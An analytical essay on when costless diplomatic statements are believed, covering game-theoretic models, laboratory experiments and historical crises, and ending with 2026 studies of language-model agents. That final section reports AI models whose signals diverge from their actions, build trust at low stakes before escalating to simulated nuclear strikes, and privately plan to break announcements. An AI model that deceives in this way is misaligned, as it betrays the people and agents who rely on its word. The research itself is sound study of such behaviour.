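The hardest objection to answer is that the babbling equilibrium survives repetition, because if A ignores B regardless of B's record, B loses nothing by bluffing. Repetition therefore makes honest talk possible but doesn't ensure it. Honest talk also breaks down if both sides know which dispute will be their last. B has no reputation left to protect in that dispute, so A ignores it. B then loses nothing by being caught bluffing in the dispute before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier dispute, back to the first. So Sartori can explain how honest diplomacy continues among states that already pay attention to each other's records,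 but not how they came to do so.

### If some speakers are honest by nature

Equilibria in which listeners ignore the speaker can disappear if listeners think there is some chance that the speaker is honest. In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) study a long-lived speaker who is either honest or opportunistic. Listeners don't know which. The honest type announces whatever suits it best, then does what it announced if it can. The opportunistic type announces and does whatever it likes. Each listener meets the speaker once, hears its current announcement, and knows only whether it kept its word on each earlier occasion.

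In their example, the speaker is a firm that can supply high or low quality. High quality is cheap to produce half the time and expensive the other half. When a customer buys high quality, the firm earns 1 if production was cheap and loses 1 if it was expensive. The firm earns nothing when it supplies low quality and the customer stays away.

A firm that always supplied high quality would therefore average zero, no better than a firm that nobody trusts. A firm that promises high quality only when it is cheap to produce, and announces low quality otherwise, averages 0.5. Similarly, in the fishing bank example, a state known for honesty can choose what to fight over, while a state known for fighting over everything has to fight even over things it doesn't want.

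Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently patient speaker of either type gets at least close to this higher payoff in *every* equilibrium. The main step is that listeners can't go on being wrong in the same direction forever. A customer in the example gains 2 from high quality and loses 3 from low quality, so it buys if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the firm will keep its promise. Suppose customers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the firm is honest, and that it promises high quality. A customer who stays away must think that the chance of a kept promise is below 60%. If the firm keeps the promise anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that it is honest by more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After four such surprises this probability is above 77%, and no customer has a reason to stay away. (This ignores what customers might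 learn from the firm's choice of announcement, which makes the actual proof much harder.)

An opportunist can also earn trust by behaving as an honest speaker would. In Joel Sobel's theory of credibility, an opportunist may do this to profit from one big lie later.

One surprising condition is that there must be some chance that the speaker can't do certain things. If both levels of quality are always possible, there are equilibria in which both types of firm earn nothing. Customers can then assume that an honest firm would never promise high quality, so an honest firm can never prove itself. But if government inspectors sometimes make low quality impossible, an honest firm must promise high quality on those occasions, so customers can no longer rule out that such a promise is honest.

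When it makes an announcement, the speaker must also nearly always know what it will be able to do. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers, and then unexpected losses abroad wiped out the surplus. A government could face the same problem if it sincerely threatened war and its parliament then refused to fund it. If this happens often, a speaker can lose its reputation for honesty even though it keeps its word whenever it can.

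Unlike in this model, threats in crises often go untested. This difference matters less than it might seem, because a rival who disbelieves a threat usually challenges the speaker, giving the speaker a chance to prove the threat was sincere.

More importantly, the result fails when the speaker's private information affects the listener's own payoff. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, high quality is good for customers in one state and bad for them in the other, and only the firm knows the state. The firm can then keep every promise without anyone learning to trust it, because customers who know what the firm will do still don't know whether they want it. Crises with interdependent values have the same problem. If B's secret is its strength, A needs to know both whether B will fight and how a war would turn out. A can't learn how a war would turn out from B's record, even if B has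 always fought when it said it would. The theorem therefore supports a reputation for honest threats better than one for honest claims about capability.

An opportunistic speaker can do worse when listeners see every past announcement and action, instead of only whether the speaker kept its word. It then has to make the same announcements as the honest type, and these may not suit it. In one example, the opportunist gets 1.75 in one equilibrium with a full record, while a simple record of kept and broken promises would guarantee it nearly 2. Fudenberg and colleagues show that listeners can see some past details without causing this loss, as long as each listener sees only a limited number.

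### When the leader holds the reputation

So far we have assumed that a reputation for honesty belongs to the state. *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith 2002) compares this case with one in which it belongs to the individual leader. In both cases, leaders keep their word so that others will believe them in later crises.

In the example above, a country that is disbelieved after a failed bluff loses 0.2 over the next two disputes. If the record of bluffing belongs to the leader, citizens can avoid this loss by choosing a new leader, who starts with a clean record. They are better off doing so as long as they lose less than 0.2 by replacing the leader. If the record belongs to the country, a new leader inherits it and citizens gain nothing from the change.

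A leader who expects to lose office if caught bluffing has more to lose from a bluff than the country does. In the simplified condition, the loss from getting caught is now the value of staying in office. With *g* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5, bluffing isn't worthwhile if office is worth at least 0.4 to the leader. Because the leader loses office immediately, long gaps between crises no longer weaken the deterrent to bluffing. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy should be more effective when leaders are accountable at home.

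This gives citizens a reason to impose *audience costs*, the punishment a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. Even if citizens aren't angry about the bluff and don't value honesty for its own sake, they want a leader whom foreigners will believe. Sartori's model shows that honest diplomacy is possible without audience costs, but Guisinger and Smith's suggests that audience costs could strengthen it.

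The mechanism does little to restrain a leader who is about to retire. It also works only if foreigners forget the bluff when the leader leaves office, which is a political version of whitewashing (escaping a bad record by taking on a new identity).

Renshon and colleagues used two survey experiments to test how far reputations belong to leaders rather than countries. One described an abstract conflict between countries A and B, and the other a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran. Respondents were told whether a country had stood firm or backed down in the past, and whether the same leader was still in charge. Past behaviour strongly affected what they expected the country to do even after a change of leader, though the effect was larger when the leader was the same. The leader's part of the effect was about half the size of the country's, so replacing the leader would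 remove only about a third of the reputation. The leader's part was larger when respondents were told that the leader had more influence over foreign policy.

These experiments measured a reputation for resolve, so they don't show that a reputation for honesty also belongs partly to the leader and partly to the country. If it does, citizens who remove a leader caught bluffing restore only part of the reputation their country lost by the bluff.

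Some evidence also counts against the prediction about accountability. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, in an article quoted by Washington Monthly, examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found no support for the claim that democracies' threats are more effective. The test is indirect because the threats were *compellent*, meaning they demanded that the other side change its behavior, whereas Sartori's B wants to keep what it has. Autocrats may also be accountable to party colleagues or generals who can remove them. Still, if elections made leaders much more believable, we would expect some sign of it in a sample of this size.

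### Limiting how often a speaker can claim high stakes

In all of these models, the listener has to find out that the speaker lied. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein 2007) suggests an approach that doesn't require checking any particular statement. If a speaker can claim only a limited number of times that something matters a great deal, it has a reason to save the claim for when it is true.

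In their simplest example, two people vote on two proposals and disagree about both. Each cares more about one proposal, and gains 2 from winning that one and 1 from winning the other. If they asked each other how strongly they felt, both would say "very", so they can only toss a coin for each proposal, and each expects to gain (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. But they could instead ask each other which proposal they care more about. If their answers differ, each wins the one that matters more to them and gains 2. If their answers are the same, they toss coins as before. Neither gains by lying, because a lie can only exchange a better chance of winning 2 for a better chance of winning 1.

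The same idea works with many decisions. Suppose A and B have ten disputes, each with a 30% chance of being vital to B. A agrees to give way when B calls an issue vital, but B must call exactly three issues vital. If vital issues are worth 10 to B and the others 2, B gains 2 by calling a minor issue vital but may lose 10 on a vital one. Jackson and Sonnenschein mention an earlier example from the economist Robert Townsend, which limits how often a person with an uncertain income can claim to have had a bad year.

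The quota won't always match the number of issues that are vital to B. Exactly three out of ten will be vital only about 27% of the time. If only two are vital, B must exaggerate once, and if four are, it must play one down. On average, B must misdescribe about 11% of its disputes when there are ten, about 4% when there are a hundred and about 1% when there are a thousand. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of decisions grows, people who are as truthful as the quota allows get close to what they would have got if everyone's preferences had been known. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected a bound in the definition of "as truthful as possible", but the theorem still holds and the share of lies still approaches zero.

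The theorem applies to any decision problem of this type, provided the outcome the rule aims for is *efficient*, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off, on average, without making someone else worse off. Without efficiency, people might gain by swapping their claims around. The decisions must also be independent, and everyone must know how often each type of preference tends to occur.

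Crises between states fit these conditions badly. Jackson and Sonnenschein have each person report on all the decisions at once, but a government in its third crisis doesn't know what the fourth will be about. It might use up its claims too early or save them for emergencies that never come. Few pairs of states have even ten serious disputes, and no authority can hold them to a quota. Secrets about strength add another problem, as they do for Fudenberg and colleagues' theorem. A nearly truthful equilibrium still exists, but there may be others that are far from truthful.

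A rival can still apply a rough version of the rule by taking a state less seriously each time it calls something vital. This would discourage exaggeration even over issues where nobody could prove a bluff. But it would also hurt an honest state that happened to face four vital disputes instead of three. Under a quota of three, A would ignore that state's fourth threat even if the first three had been truthful, whereas in Sartori's model the state could make the threat and carry it out with its reputation intact.

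## Whether governments and people believe costless statements

All these models assume that listeners understand the game and draw the right conclusions from what they hear and remember. Experimenters can check this directly because they set the payoffs and know when a player is lying. This is harder to check for governments because archives seldom show what a state would have done if its rival had defied its threat.

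### Private threats in the laboratory

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had students play a game in which a defender meets eight possible entrants in turn. Each entrant chooses whether to challenge, and the defender fights or gives way if challenged. One defender in three was "strong" and earned more by fighting. The others were weak and earned 160 points for giving way but 70 for fighting. Entrants didn't know which kind they faced, but they could see how the defender had answered earlier challenges.

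The students played the whole sequence five times without communication. Then the experimenters required the defender to send each entrant a message, before that entrant chose, saying either that it would fight a challenge or that it wouldn't. Only that entrant saw the message, so a defender lost nothing by breaking its word. Every defender wants to be left alone, so in theory all of them should threaten to fight and every entrant should ignore the threat.

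Defenders threatened to fight 91% of the time, but the threats still deterred entrants. Without messages, 83% of first entrants challenged, compared with only 38% after a threat. Even if every entrant had challenged the few defenders who admitted they wouldn't fight, the overall rate with messages would have been only about 44%. Threats also deterred second entrants, at least when the first had stayed out and they hadn't seen how the defender would respond to a challenge. In that case, all of them challenged without messages, and 52% did after a threat. From the third entrant on, threats no longer deterred anyone, presumably because entrants could now judge a defender by what it had done.

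Weak defenders also fought the first entrant about 16 percentage points more often when they could send messages. This result is less certain because it comes from 16 people and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance. A few defenders kept making threats after backing down. Entrants then challenged 85% of the time instead of 95%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Tingley and Walter suggest that entrants listened to threats because a threat showed that the defender understood the game. A weak defender does well to fight the first entrant, because this may deter the next seven, and someone who threatens to fight has probably worked this out. In the standard theory, the first entrant should stay out even without a threat. The 83% entry rate is therefore the odd result, and threats moved play closer to the theory. If this explanation is right, the threats were more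 informative about the defender's competence than about its type.

All the students played the silent version first, so experience may account for part of the change, although Tingley and Walter found little sign of learning among entrants during the silent games. The experiment also couldn't test the effect of a reputation for honesty, because later entrants never saw the threats and couldn't know who had broken one. An experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan, which Tingley and Walter summarise, comes closer to testing this. The same two people bargained repeatedly, and those who lied did better at first but were later punished by their partners.

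### More truth than the theory allows

Other experimenters have tested Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, showed one student, the sender, a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent a message about it to another student, the receiver, who picked an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, and the sender earned most if the action exceeded it by a known amount, called the bias. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

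The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what the students did. A correlation of 1 between number and message means the message reveals the number completely, and 0 means it reveals nothing.

| Bias | Number and message: theory | Number and message: actual | Message and action: theory | Message and action: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
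| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

In Cai and Wang's experiment, talk became less informative as interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But except at the smallest bias, senders revealed more, and receivers relied on their messages more, than the theory predicts. At a bias of 4, where messages should carry no information, the true number averaged 3.25 when the sender's message was "5". Cai and Wang found no clear movement towards the equilibrium in a 31-round session.

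Receivers did not benefit from this extra honesty. At a bias of 4 they averaged 65.8 points, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The messages were informative, but receivers took them too literally. Based on the frequencies that Cai and Wang report, a receiver who heard "5" would have averaged about 80 points by choosing 3, compared with about 70 by choosing 5.

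Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, call overcommunication a persistent theme of experiments with one sender and one receiver. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found it among Taiwanese students, though behaviour was closer to the theory in a simpler game with three states. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports little evidence that senders use the vague intervals of the equilibrium. They tend to add something to the true number.

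The survey also covers an experiment on how messages acquire meaning. Six senders and six receivers with identical interests could communicate only with the messages "A" and "B", which had no meaning at the start. They understood each other 48% of the time in the first round, no better than chance, and 95% of the time by the twentieth. They did much worse if they couldn't see what others had sent before. People can therefore escape a babbling equilibrium without prior agreement if they want the same thing and have a shared memory. Rivals in a crisis don't want the same thing, and they may not have a shared memory either.

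### A price on lying

One explanation for overcommunication is that some people don't think far ahead. Cai and Wang sorted about three-quarters of their subjects into types such as senders who always tell the truth, receivers who always believe, and others who reason one step further than these. Another explanation is that lying itself has drawbacks for the liar, in which case the talk is not quite cheap talk. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions penalties if someone checks, the effort of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying.

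Take again the general who needs 30% of the reserves and wants 35%. Suppose now that the general loses *k* times the square of any misstatement, on top of the usual loss from getting the wrong amount:

(*a* − θ − *b*)² + *k*(*m* − θ)²

Here *m* is the amount the general asks for, *a* what the minister sends, θ the true need and *b* the bias. Away from the ends of the scale, the general can overstate the need by *b*/*k* and the minister can subtract exactly that, with neither having a reason to change. Suppose the true need is 0.30, *b* = 0.05 and *k* = 1. The general asks for 0.35 and gets 0.30, for a total loss of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Asking for 0.40 would bring the desired 0.35, but the larger lie would raise the total loss to 0.01. Telling the truth would bring only 0.25, and the total loss would also be 0.01. So the general exaggerates, but the minister can still work out the true need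 exactly from the request.

No general can ask for more than all the reserves, so those with high needs end up making the same request. Kartik proves that on a bounded scale some of this bunching remains however strong the deterrent to lying is. The weaker the deterrent, the larger the exaggeration and the more generals bunch at the top.

This fits the laboratory senders, who exaggerate but remain informative, better than it fits the receivers. Receivers in Kartik's model correct for the exaggeration, but those in Cai and Wang's experiment would have earned more by ignoring the messages, so some of them must have been too trusting.

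A dislike of lying would have to be much stronger in a crisis to make warnings credible. In the earlier example where A offers either 10 or 40, an irresolute B who bluffs successfully gains 30 out of a prize of 100. B is resolute with probability 0.3, so A will respond to a warning only if fewer than about 43% of irresolute Bs would bluff. More than about 57% would therefore have to dislike lying more than they want the 30. A foreign minister who thinks the country's security is at stake is less likely to stay honest than a student who would give up only a dollar or two by doing so.

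### Two warnings that failed

Unlike the students in most of these experiments, governments have a history with each other. Sartori uses her theory of reputation for honesty to explain why rivals disbelieved two warnings that turned out to be true.

China's warning about the 38th parallel came after a summer of threats over Taiwan. At the start of 1950 the new Communist government listed capturing the island among the army's tasks for the year. On 27 June, two days after the Korean War began, President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. Zhou Enlai denounced this as aggression and declared that China would still liberate Taiwan, but no invasion followed. In Sartori's terms, the United States had called a bluff, so when Zhou threatened to fight in Korea three months later, his threat was less credible than it might have been.

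This account is plausible, but the Taiwan threats were not bluffs in the strict sense. China had meant to invade until the American Seventh Fleet blocked the way. It had also announced that it would take Hainan, and it did so by May. A careful listener might have concluded that China carried out its threats when it could, and the Seventh Fleet could not stop troops from crossing the Yalu. American officials also had other reasons for doubt. Acheson's remark about "sheer madness" was a judgement of China's interests, not of its honesty. Truman later wrote that Panikkar, who delivered the warning, had often played the Communists' game, so part of the bad reputation was Panikkar's rather than China's.

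By 1914 Russia had recently backed down twice. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in October 1908, and Russia supported Serbia's protests until March 1909, when Germany demanded that Russia accept the annexation. Russia, still weak after its defeat by Japan, gave in. In late 1912 Serbian troops reached the Adriatic, and Austria insisted that Serbia must not keep a port there. Russia backed Serbia at first, and even kept conscripts in the army after they were due to go home, but then gave way again. On Sartori's reading, Germany and Austria discounted what Russia said in July 1914 because it had backed down in these two crises.

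Jagow's prediction of "blustering" fits this well. In the same letter, however, he argued that Russia was not ready to fight yet and would be much stronger in a few years. He could have made that judgement about current military power without knowing anything about 1909. It is also debatable whether Russia had been caught in a lie. In 1909 it supported Serbia without clearly promising to fight, so its retreat mainly hurt its reputation for resolve.

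Sartori later tested the theory on militarised disputes between 1816 and 1993. According to Tingley and Walter's summary, diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting only if the speaker had already made its words credible through the costly use of force. This supports the idea that a speaker's credibility depends on its record, though a record of using force may show toughness as much as honesty. The evidence on alliances is more clearly about honesty. An article in War on the Rocks reports that researchers have found that countries which keep their alliance commitments are more sought after as allies and get better terms than countries which break them.

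### Which Soviet statements alarmed the White House

Cases like these depend on a few quotations. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* instead uses more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union threatened to cut off Western access to West Berlin. Katagiri and Min took private Soviet statements from State Department cables, public ones from American transcripts of broadcasts and press releases, and American reactions from White House papers. They classified about 1,900 passages by hand, based on whether the passages expressed Soviet willingness to use force, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also counted 91 hostile actions reported in newspapers, mostly soldiers stopping military convoys.

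The White House produced about 2.5 documents a week that expressed concern about Soviet resolve. Each hostile action led to additional documents over the following weeks, equal in total to 12–15% of one week's output. The increase was 5–8% for each private threat by a senior official and 2–3% for each public threat. Katagiri and Min attribute this order to noise. The Soviet Union made thousands of public statements about Berlin, and a public speech addresses several audiences at once, while a private message has one recipient and usually makes one point.

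All of these effects are small. One private threat from a senior Soviet official was associated with at most about a fifth of a document. The order of the last two is also uncertain because, judging by the standard errors, the gap between private and public threats by senior officials could easily be chance. The gap is clearer only when statements by people of every rank are included. The method also can't establish causation, since tension in Berlin might have led the Soviets to make threats and the White House to worry in the same week.

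Still, the result fits poorly with the view that only costly statements count, because private threats, which should be the least costly, did at least as well as public ones. It doesn't show that American officials trusted the Soviet Union's word. Khrushchev's Berlin ultimatums offer a small test of whether they did. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, and by May 1959 he had dropped the demand. After he issued another in June 1961, Kennedy went on television to discuss the danger of nuclear war and the need for fallout shelters. A listener who ignored known bluffers would have dismissed the second ultimatum. But Kennedy was a new president, and the stakes may have been too high to ignore even an unlikely threat.

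*Fighting words* (McManus 2014) measures how resolved American presidents sounded in public statements during militarised disputes, and finds that the United States was more likely to prevail when the president sounded more resolved. These statements were not cheap talk, since a president who backs down after a public threat may lose support at home. The correlation also doesn't prove that the statements helped the United States prevail, because presidents may talk toughest when they already intend to fight or expect to win.

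### Past retreats and new challenges

Sceptics doubt that a state's record matters much. Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), studied crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. In his theory, leaders blame an adversary's retreat on the circumstances, so they don't expect it to retreat again. Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), studied Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War. He found no sign that they predicted an opponent's behaviour from its earlier retreats, and found that they judged it by its current power and interests.

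*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2015) argues that Mercer and Press were wrong to look for evidence of reputation in what leaders said during crises. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the past to judge what the other side cares about, and they discuss its "interests" without mentioning how they formed that view. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had preferred a deal to force ever since Suez in 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. After the invasion began, Argentine officials said only that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight, so a historian who read only the papers from the crisis would find no sign that reputation had mattered.

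Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore asked who gets challenged, using a list of 2,332 militarised incidents from 1816 to 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force in the past ten years, and gave recent cases more weight. Their main findings were:

- A country that yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that hadn't yielded in ten years, even after they allowed for how often it got into disputes.
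- Countries that had watched from outside reacted too, but less strongly. For them, the increase was about 60%.
- A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face another territorial challenge. Yielding over other issues had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and it may have had none.
- A change of leader made no detectable difference.

These results are difficult to reconcile with the claim that nobody remembers a retreat, although the same factor might explain both why a country yields and why it is challenged later, for example a weakness that the data don't capture. The results are more compatible with sceptics' doubts about how far a reputation formed on one issue carries over to others. The last finding is also evidence against the idea that citizens can restore their country's credibility simply by replacing the leader.

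But all of this evidence is about resolve. In these data, a country that said it wouldn't fight and then gave way counts the same as one that threatened war and gave way. The other side's evidence is also about resolve. Even if Mercer and Press are right that leaders don't infer weakness from a retreat, leaders might still stop believing a state whose threats have proved false. Sartori's theory requires only that leaders remember the false threats.

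### Bluffs that nobody discovers

A better test would compare states that others had caught bluffing with states that had told the truth, but historians can't count the bluffs that succeeded. In the earlier illustration of Sartori's model, B makes 80 threats in 100 disputes, 20 of them bluffs, and A challenges half of each kind. A exposes ten bluffs when B backs down. The other ten succeed, as do 30 sincere threats, and an outside observer can't tell which of these 40 threats were bluffs. A historian with a complete record of events would therefore find 10 bluffs in 80 threats and conclude that B bluffed half as often as it did.

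A private threat that works may leave no dispute to record, so crises are not a fair sample for studying whether threats succeed. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, shows that this bias can reverse the expected result. Suppose 100 states are considering a challenge to a defender that obviously cares a great deal about the issue. Perhaps 90 decide against it, and the other ten are so determined that nothing the defender says will stop them. If the defender had seemed to care little, 60 might have challenged it, and 30 of those might have withdrawn once it threatened to fight. In the data, the threats of the defender with the strong interest then always fail, while those of the defender with the weak interest work half the time, even though the first defender deterred far more challenges.

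## What AI agents' messages reveal about what they do

Unlike historians, researchers who use language models as players can record both a model's messages and its later actions, and they can rerun the same crisis. In 2026 several of them did this with models from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and others. The figures below describe the models and prompts tested, and stronger models have come out since.

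### Signals and actions in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports the experiment that most resembles a crisis between states. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On every turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, publicly signaled what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Payne scores the actions on a ladder from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A model's memory of its rival's conduct faded over time, but occasions when the rival had gone far beyond its stated intentions stayed vivid.

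| Model | Signal matched action | Rivals rated its signals highly credible | Rivals rated its signals not credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21% | 21% |

The ratings followed the record reasonably well, but the averages don't show how much Claude's reliability varied with the level of escalation. Claude's actions below 200 on the ladder, the range that covers conventional moves and nuclear posturing, matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, only 27% matched, and 70% were more aggressive than the signal. Above 500, 60% were more aggressive than the signal. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust at low stakes, and notes that rivals failed to adapt to it although their memories contained the evidence.

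These percentages group Claude's turns by the action it took, but a rival needs to know how often a given signal matches the action that follows. Suppose Claude sends 100 low signals, then takes low actions after 90 of them and launches nuclear strikes after the other ten. Its low signals would be accurate 90% of the time, even though all ten strikes exceeded their signals. The rivals may therefore have had less reason to adapt than the percentages suggest.

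The timing of the signals matters even more, because both sides chose at the same moment and neither could read the other's signal until the following turn, when it could also see the action. So a signal could not warn a rival about the action it described. It could only add to the sender's record or, if it was a conditional threat, refer to later turns. The rules also rewarded overshooting, because the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory.

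### A reputation that failed at the deadline

Twelve of the 21 games had a fixed deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 to 900. Claude's record fell from six wins out of six to two out of six. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

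In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 mostly signalled restraint and then acted accordingly. Its rivals believed the signals and took territory. Like the government that gave up the fishing bank, GPT-5.2 kept its reputation for honesty but damaged its reputation for resolve.

In games with a deadline, the same expectations misled GPT-5.2's rivals. In one game, Claude noted GPT-5.2's "100% reliability over 5 turns" and predicted more conventional operations, just before GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons. In another, GPT-5.2 signalled level 350 on turn 18 but acted at level 80. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 habitually did less than it said, and predicted a conventional offensive. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign at level 725, which a simulated accident then raised to all-out war.

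Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for empty threats. But GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 was also 725, which exactly matched the action it chose. Gemini couldn't read that signal in time, and its comments suggest that Gemini might not have believed it. A listener in Sartori's model would have ignored GPT-5.2's signals, whereas Gemini took GPT-5.2's record of empty threats as evidence that it would hold back at the end.

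The accidents made players' records harder to interpret. Between 5% and 15% of nuclear-level actions came out one to three steps higher than the player had chosen. Only that player knew this was an accident, so to its rival it looked like the player had broken its word.

### Whether credibility sped up the fighting

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict instead of deterring it, but the self-play games can't show this, because each model played only one and each game used a different scenario. The evidence is the game in which Claude played itself. Both sides found each other highly credible, reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other, but they played all 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear posturing. The two copies of Gemini had little credibility with each other and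 reached the nuclear part on turn 1. The games do illustrate that the effect of being believed depends on whether a speaker threatens attack or promises restraint.

Threats seldom worked in these games. The rival chose a less aggressive action after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were threats or posturing rather than strikes. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Payne's players never made offers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI agent can get a larger offer through what it says.

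### Promises that the models did not make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models do what they have publicly announced. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, three versions of GPT-5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each model played each of six standard games once, with no later rounds in which a broken promise could count against it. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for the smaller Qwen3 model to 68.2% for Gemini.

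However, none of the models had chosen its announcement. Each model's prompt contained what it had "publicly announced", what the others had announced, and an instruction to maximise its payout. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations, which makes the models comparable. But because the announcements were assigned, much of what they count as promise-breaking may be indifference to a sentence in the prompt.

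GPT-5-mini broke its assigned announcement 83% of the time in all three games with six possible actions and 50% of the time in all three games with two. Those are the rates we would expect if the announcement had no effect on it. In the public goods game, for example, a player has five tokens and earns most by contributing none, whatever the others do. The assigned announcement is equally often 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so a player that ignores it and always contributes nothing will break it five times out of six. In a game with two possible actions, a player that ignores its announcement will break it half the time. The smaller Qwen3 model, unlike GPT-5-mini, contributed exactly what the prompt said it had announced in every public goods scenario.

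Shi and colleagues also asked whether the models realised that they were breaking their word. GPT-5.1 scored the reasoning in 20,428 such cases from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic discussion of the deception). Most models received mostly low scores, and Shi and colleagues conclude that models usually break their word because they pursue payoffs without reflection, not because they intend to deceive. The finding is hard to interpret because the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning" and the models had made no promise that they might remember.

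### Announcements that the models chose

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent privately planned what to do and say, made its announcement after reading those of the agents before it, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, which it could consult in the next round.

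How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the model and the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in 1,000 decisions in the Weakest Link game, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group and players have little reason to mislead each other. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where each player hopes someone else will make a sacrifice, the same model broke its word 61.9% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 10.2% to 98.6%.

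An agent can break its announcement without hurting anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive meal is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gains 3 if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive meal gets 5 more in value and pays only a fifth of the extra cost, so everyone is tempted to switch. GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7% of the time, ordered the expensive meal, and earned 2.00 per round. Llama broke its announcement 98.4% of the time but earned 2.99, because it announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one. Anyone who had watched Llama for a few rounds could have predicted its order almost perfectly, even though its announcements were nearly always false.

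In the games where agents broke their word most, they had already written more than 90% of the breaches into their private plans. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models mostly don't notice when they break their word. The prompts probably account for some of the difference, because the second study asked each agent what it planned to do and what it would say, then showed it the plan again before the announcement and before the action. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

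Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude broke its announcement in every first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but in only 6% of second rounds and 12–28% of later ones. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, about nine in ten agents announced the cheap meal in the first round and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them announced and ordered the expensive meal. Their average trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, though nobody earned more. They trusted each other to be honest about their orders, since everyone continued to free-ride.

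### When one model reads announcements differently

Honesty did not spread in every mixed group. In the Diner's Dilemma, one Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. It widened when Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else.

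Shi and colleagues explain that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. Llama therefore orders the cheap meal when the others announce it, and pays for their expensive ones. The payoffs show how often this happened. If the four others always order the expensive meal, Llama gets 2 when it does the same and −1.8 when it orders the cheap one. Its averages then imply that it ordered the cheap meal in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% of rounds with Claude. (The others' earnings fit the same percentages.)

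Credulity probably doesn't fully explain why Llama kept losing, because in groups made up only of Llama agents, each heard the others announce the expensive meal and still ordered the cheap one nearly every time. Sartori's theory requires a listener who stops believing a speaker caught lying. Whatever the cause, Llama did not learn to protect itself, even with a ten-round record of broken announcements and trust scores attached.

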